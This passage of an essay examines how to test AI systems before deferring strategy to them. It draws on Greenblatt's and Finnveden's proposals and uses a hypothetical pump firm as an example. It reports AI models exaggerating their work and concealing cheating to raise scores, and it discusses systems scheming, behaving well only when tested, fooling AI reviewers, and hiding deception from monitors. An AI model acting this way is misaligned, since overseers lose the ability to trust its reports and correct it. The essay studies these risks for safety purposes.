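| The decision and any reason for departing from the advice | At the vote | Checking whether overruling the system helps |
| The outcomes, by measures chosen before the vote | On dates set in advance | Comparing the system's forecasts with the directors' |

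The second row is the easiest to leave out and the hardest to fill in later. Suppose IHC's directors followed Aiden's advice in 18 of 20 decisions. If they had already preferred the same option in 17 of those 18, the advice changed one decision. If they had already preferred it in only eight, the advice changed ten, and those ten are the ones to examine.

The log has to include every recommendation, including the unsuccessful ones. Someone outside the office that runs the system should hold a copy that the office can't edit. If the cabinet papers are confidential, the state auditor could hold it. The auditor would publish only the number of forecasts scored, the share that couldn't be scored, and the system's average score next to the ministers' own. The ministers should decide at the start which results would end the appointment, because they may find it embarrassing to dismiss the system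 after two years of public praise.

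## A proposal for testing AI systems before handing strategy to them

The UAE and IHC gave their AI advisers no vote. Some AI safety researchers expect AI companies to go much further and let AI systems decide how to manage the dangers of AI. In *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (February 2026), Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, describes tests that a company could run before handing over those decisions.

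### What deference means

Greenblatt defines deferring to AI systems as letting them do virtually all the work of building better successors, handling outside threats and making strategic decisions. They would decide, for example, when to train a more capable model, how much safety work to do first, and how to respond to a reckless competitor. Under full deference, people trust the systems with everything and would be in trouble if the systems turned out to want power for themselves. A company can also defer only partly, by keeping some tasks or some means of control. Either way, Greenblatt wants the systems to accept correction and shutdown, and wants people to keep the long-run decisions about values, such as how the world should be governed.

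He expects companies to defer to AI because keeping people involved will become uncompetitive as it improves. He would much prefer more time and considers a rushed handover hugely risky, but he plans for one because there may be no choice.

The first systems wouldn't have to be perfect. If they were well-intentioned, wise and competent enough, they would make their successors better in all three respects, and those successors would do the same. Greenblatt calls this range of starting points the "Basin of Good Deference". He tentatively gives systems that start well a better than 90% chance of managing the risks, even with only about a month's lead over the dangers. The tests would have to establish that the first systems do start well.

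Success at a company's ordinary work wouldn't show that an AI system has good strategic judgment. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Greenblatt described AI research as a fairly verifiable task, in which a system can try many things and improve on various metrics. Strategy offers much less feedback, so a system could become excellent at training new models and still be a poor judge of whether to train them. Greenblatt expects companies to fix faults that quickly cost them money, but he sees no such pressure to improve judgment in fields where feedback is poor.

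### Borrowing a field that people can check

Greenblatt thinks the most thorough tests would use a field that people understand better than AI safety. For instance, physicists have done extensive research on string theory, so they could check an AI system's work on it. Testers would remove later results from the training data, let the system work from an early state of the field, and see whether it made sensible progress. If filtering proved too difficult, they could use a model with an early training cutoff, though such models are much weaker.

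This test could show whether a system can keep making progress over a long time in a confusing field. Strategists need that ability too, because boards and governments never get a complete list of the right questions. But nobody can check a decision to enter a market line by line, as a physicist can check a derivation. Greenblatt concedes that historical examples are a poorer test of strategic decisions than of research.

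He also suggests testing systems on unpublished research held by two AI safety groups, MIRI and CLR, which may resemble the hardest-to-check research that a company would delegate to an AI system. Testers could ask a system to reproduce or improve on the findings. The findings shouldn't be in the training data, so this avoids most of the leakage that spoils ordinary backtests.

For strategy, however, the unpublished answer is an opinion. Suppose a group of researchers privately concluded in 2022 that a certain treaty would backfire. A system that reaches the same conclusion has shown that it can reason like the group, which may have been wrong. If the system disagrees, someone has to judge whether the system or the group is mistaken. The test can still help detect a system that misses considerations the researchers found important.

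### Trial work, exams and temptations

A company can also give the system real work in the field it may take over. Greenblatt expects companies to hand over tasks gradually, which gives them time to watch for problems. These trials can cover years of work. Suppose the systems would work for five months after the handover at 50 times human speed, so each copy would do about 21 years of work. In a one-month trial at the same speed, each copy would do about four years of work, so testers would have to extrapolate by only a factor of five.

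The greater difficulty is checking the results. In some fields, people need months or years to review a project that would have taken them years to carry out. The trial also has to leave out the most dangerous actions, such as building a smarter AI or lobbying a government. It could therefore show how a system handles small strategic problems and whether it reports its doubts, but it would not test the decisions that worry people most.

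Exams and interviews take fewer resources. Testers might ask a system to reproduce expert judgments on a few narrow conceptual problems, or at least to justify its answers adequately. They might also have another AI score how closely its answers match the experts'. Greenblatt calls this a flawed proxy, because the best answer may differ from the experts' best guess. These scores can help show whether a change has improved a skill, but developers need a test that takes more resources to establish whether the skill is good enough. For example, a strategic exam could reveal that a system ignores how competitors will respond, but a high mark wouldn't show that the system can run a company.

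Other tests check whether the system will do something the testers wouldn't want when that is an easy way to reach a goal, such as a high score. The directors of the pump firm could give an AI system access to the file that records its own forecasts and check whether it changes an old one. A system that falsifies its record is unfit to decide on a takeover, but this test doesn't measure judgment, which may be terrible even in an honest system.

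Greenblatt's most relevant idea for strategy is to test a model on forecasting, a task developers would never have trained it to do. They would give it huge resources, ask for the most accurate forecasts it could make, and compare those forecasts with what happened. A model that tried its hardest might train a copy of itself to forecast, notice that the copy had learned from a different kind of data, and combine several methods. This would test whether the model uses its full abilities on a task that nobody has rewarded it for, as it would have to do when deciding strategy. If developers had already trained it to forecast, a good result might show only that it had learned forecasting.

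### From checkable to uncheckable work

All these tests use tasks that people can at least partly check, but a company wants to know how a model behaves when they can't. Greenblatt proposes measuring how behavior changes as supervision gets worse. Developers would train several versions of a model, varying the quality of the supervision and the length of the supervised tasks. They would then test each version on longer and harder tasks than it had trained on.

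Suppose they train three versions with supervisors who have ten minutes, an hour or a day to check each answer. A panel of experts then spends a month checking how the versions did on much harder problems. The figures are invented:

| Time to check each training answer | Sound answers, training method A | Sound answers, training method B |
|---|---|---|
| Ten minutes | 40% | 76% |
| One hour | 60% | 78% |
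| One day | 80% | 79% |

Both methods look equally good with a full day's supervision. But method A's result depends heavily on how well people could check the training answers, so there is little reason to expect sound work from it on problems that nobody can check. Method B's result depends much less on those checks, so it is the better candidate for a handover, even though method A scores slightly higher with the best supervision.

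This comparison is the proposal's best answer to uncheckable work. It can also expose models that have learned to please weak supervisors, since their scores should drop when better supervisors grade them. But the month-long check still has to be right. If the experts share a mistaken belief about strategy, both methods may reproduce it, and the table won't reveal it. Greenblatt doesn't expect results as clean as these and thinks developers will have to rely partly on best guesses. Only a model's developer can run such an experiment, so the pump firm would have to ask its provider for the results.

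### Who keeps the strategic choices

Greenblatt doubts that his tests would provide high levels of assurance. He expects them to produce evidence useful for improving systems, but warns that the testing would be a mess if a company had only a few months for it. A reader of the version of *How do we more safely defer to AIs* on the forum LessWrong asked why researchers can't build many of the tests in advance. They probably can, since collecting old cases and writing exams doesn't require the final system, although checking its long projects does.

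Greenblatt suggests that if strategic judgment were the only thing a company couldn't test, people could temporarily keep making the strategic decisions and let AI systems do the rest. This would slow the company down, but later systems might take over strategy once someone found a way to test it. Another reader also thought it safer for people to plan the broad direction and leave mainly the implementation to AI.

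This is the most useful part of the proposal for an ordinary firm. The pump firm's directors decide on a takeover perhaps once in several years, so they lose little by taking a week over it. If an AI company's systems worked at 50 times human speed, making them wait a week would lose the company the equivalent of almost a year of human work.

However, letting the directors keep the final vote may not reduce the need for testing by much. Greenblatt mentions having people make the final strategic decisions with the AI's advice, but he isn't sure the AI could safely be any less trustworthy or wise than under full deference. If the AI finds the options, gathers the evidence and estimates the consequences, the directors may have little basis for disagreeing with it.

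Even a perfect test would need a standard to compare the system with. Greenblatt proposes the judgment of top human experts, although they disagree strongly about what to do. He would have the systems combine several ways of thinking. A LessWrong reader objected that the experts don't do this, since each acts on their own views. Greenblatt replied that he had taken such biases into account, but conceded that AI companies might prefer their own way of thinking to a mixture.

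Companies might also dislike what a wise adviser tells them. An honest system might call its own developer reckless, and the developer could train it to stop. The pump firm's directors would be similarly tempted if their adviser kept criticizing the chief executive's favorite acquisition. A test of judgment should therefore include questions whose honest answers are unwelcome.

Greenblatt would decide when to hand over by comparing the handover with the alternatives, so he doesn't require a passing mark. With very little time left, it could make sense to defer to systems that would probably fail. That reasoning applies only in an emergency. The pump firm can decline to buy its rival, so weak evidence about its AI system is a good reason to wait.

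### Good behavior that depends on the test

Greenblatt assumes that testing isn't badly misleading. He sets aside scheming, in which a system with its own aims deliberately behaves well until misbehaving would serve those aims, as well as systems that act differently because they notice a test but have no hidden plan. He considers scheming a large part of the difficulty but treats it as a separate problem, so his tests are only as reliable as whatever other method is used to rule scheming out.

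Testers can't take for granted the proposal's assumption that a model will behave the same way after testing. In 2025 and 2026, researchers found that leading models could often tell tests from real use, and that some behaved better when they believed they were being tested. These findings don't show that the models were scheming.

A little algebra shows what this does to a track record. Let p be the initial probability that a system behaves well only because it is tested, and u the chance that any one test catches it by surprise and makes it misbehave. Suppose a trustworthy system always passes. After n independent tests without a failure, the probability that the system is untrustworthy is

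p(1 − u)ⁿ / [p(1 − u)ⁿ + 1 − p]

For an initial probability of 5% and 1,000 passed tests, the results are:

| Chance that a test catches the system by surprise | Probability that it is untrustworthy afterwards |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.0002% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4.5% |
| None | 5% |

If the system recognizes every test, the testers would learn nothing from running more of the same kind. They would learn far more from a smaller number of tests that it can't recognize.

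A system's record can also include real decisions, but small ones don't rule out scheming. A scheming system has no reason to reveal itself over an order for bearings when it may later control a company takeover. The first high-stakes decision is then also the first time the system would gain from misbehaving, and it can probably recognize that decision as real, because the amount of money, the lawyers' letters and the months of preparation would be hard to fake in a test.

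If a system has made 1,000 small decisions without a serious failure, its failure rate on similar decisions is probably below about 0.3%. Even if the system isn't scheming, that estimate doesn't cover the first decision that could ruin the firm.

Greenblatt mentions a few partial remedies. Testers could try to read the system's internal reasoning, or deceive it about the tests, if necessary by building a fake world. He also recommends handing strategy to systems only slightly more capable than the job requires, rather than waiting for the most powerful model, because less capable systems are less likely to scheme and easier to control.

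### Work that looks better than it is

A system can also fail in ordinary ways that tests miss. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, which Greenblatt published in April 2026, describes his experience with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. On difficult tasks that were hard to check, the models often exaggerated what they had done, played down problems and claimed to have finished when they hadn't. In one case, he had a model merge several approaches to raising a score on a task. One approach obviously involved cheating, which the model didn't mention but acknowledged immediately when he asked.

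He found that a second AI acting as reviewer helped but could be fooled. Its ratings sometimes bore little relation to actual progress, because attempts that involved cheating accomplished less but looked better. That is worrying for a board that plans to have one AI system check another's strategy memo.

These observations come from one researcher who deliberately pushed the models to their limits, and newer models have since replaced the ones he tested. Greenblatt gave a 70% chance that such problems would be greatly reduced within a year on tasks like his, but he thought they would very likely persist on tasks where human experts disagree and quick checks don't help. He suspects that training has rewarded apparent success on tasks that are hard to grade, and strategic advice is among the hardest to grade.

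He also found that the models behaved worse than he expected from Anthropic's published descriptions. He attributes this partly to his unusual use of them and partly to Anthropic having improved its models against its own measures. So a good test result from the developer may not carry over to a different kind of task, even if the model hides nothing deliberately. The pump firm's directors can at least ask an adviser which parts of the analysis it skipped, since the models often admitted such gaps when asked.

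### Replacing people who also make mistakes

Some AI safety researchers argue that before handing strategy to an AI, a company only has to show that the AI is at least as capable and trustworthy as the staff it replaces, since people also leak secrets, make mistakes and sometimes seek power. To test capability, the company would treat the AI like a job applicant, with interviews, trial work and a long project that reproduces research missing from its training data. To establish trust, the company would show that the AI behaves at least as safely as people do in tests, that the tests resemble the real task, and that the AI isn't faking its good behavior. The researchers argue that if all three hold, it would be odd for the AI's behavior to suddenly get worse.

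Years of work don't resemble a short test, so defenders of this argument would extend trust in steps. A system that people trust for three months of work would help to create and check one that can work for six, which would do the same for one that can work for a year. Going from three months to 16 years takes only six doublings. Each step is small, and each system would look for faults that had arisen and correct them before they grew.

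Critics have attacked almost every step. The most basic objection is that people who can't tell good arguments from bad ones can't train a system to produce good ones by rewarding what they like. If the judges of an essay contest always give the prize to the most reassuring entry, a model trained on their choices will learn to reassure. Defenders answer that developers could train the system to imitate how careful people change their minds in response to evidence, rather than to repeat those people's current conclusions. This is a better target, but developers would still need to recognize careful reasoning on questions where they can't check the answer.

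Another objection is that if developers find deceptive reasoning and train the model until they no longer see it, they may have taught the model to hide the deception rather than removed it. Defenders propose keeping some detection methods out of training and using them only as checks. That helps as long as the model doesn't also learn to evade those methods, but developers may not be able to tell whether it has.

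The criticism most relevant to strategy applies even if the AI system isn't deceptive. A kind and honest musician suddenly put in charge of an economy might ruin it, because running an economy takes different skills. Nobody would conclude that the musician had been faking kindness. Similarly, an AI system could pass every test of honesty and still choose the wrong acquisition.

The comparison with people is still useful for the pump firm, because its directors have never proved that they are good at acquisitions either. The firm can fairly hold the directors and the AI system to the same standard, with one exception. The system carries the added risk that many firms using it will share its mistakes.

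### Experiments on misleading advice

In a 2024 essay for Forethought, Lukas Finnveden proposed testing how an AI system affects the people who listen to it, rather than testing the system alone. He wants experiments on which kinds of arguments and ways of working with an AI lead people to the truth and which mislead them.

Researchers would find out what works on forecasts that look one to twelve months ahead, because those outcomes arrive soon enough to learn from. They would then apply the lessons to longer forecasts, for which no outcomes are available yet. Finnveden wants the lessons in a form that people can understand, such as "arguments from analogy tend to work poorly". An enormous prompt that happens to give good results would be a poor basis for trusting longer forecasts, because nobody could explain why it should still work.

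In some experiments, the AI would do its best to help. In others, a separate team would make it as subtly misleading as possible, and researchers would see whether people noticed. For the pump firm, an invented version might have 60 managers forecast which suppliers will deliver late this year:

| Adviser | Managers' average Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| None | 0.20 |
| AI that tries to help | 0.14 |
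| AI that tries to mislead | 0.31 |

The second row is encouraging on its own. The third shows the managers can't tell good advice from bad, so the improvement depends entirely on the AI's good intentions. If they had scored 0.21 with the misleading adviser, they would have shown some ability to protect themselves. The firm could then look for habits, such as asking for the strongest opposing argument, that preserve the benefit of good advice and reduce the harm from bad advice.

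Finnveden concludes that if the misleading AI fools people, they should assume that a scheming system could mislead them about medium-term and long-term forecasts, and probably also about short-term ones in rare, high-stakes situations that it could recognize. For example, a system's excellent record of forecasting monthly sales would then be weak evidence that its forecast for the week of a takeover bid could be trusted.

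These experiments have to start early because managers already know what happened last year, even if researchers keep recent events out of a model's training data. They also need to cover the right topics, since people may spot a misleading argument about computer code more easily than one about a political agreement. Researchers would still be assuming that results over one year hold over five, and a kind of argument that works well for predicting late deliveries may fail when an entire industry changes.

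### Waiting for the memo to come true

A common reply to these worries is that much strategic work gets easier to check with time. If a memo makes predictions, people can read it again in six months and see which came true. Developers could have the AI suggest when to review its advice and use the results for training.

This reply works for part of the problem. Six months after the pump firm's AI system recommends a takeover, the directors can score some of the forecasts in its memo, but they still won't know whether the takeover was a good decision. Some questions about AI safety, such as whether a research program is on the right track, may also remain disputed years later.

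Waiting is also a bigger problem when the systems are fast. In Greenblatt's scenario, a system working at 50 times human speed would do 25 years of work during the six months it took to check its first memo. Much of that work might depend on the memo's mistakes.

Greenblatt warns of a further risk, that training on delayed results could teach AI systems to pursue apparent success over longer periods and to interfere with later measurements. An adviser rewarded for results after six months might recommend postponing factory maintenance, which raises profits until the machines start to fail in the second year. Developers could therefore check the advice again after two years and keep those later results out of training so that they remain an independent test.
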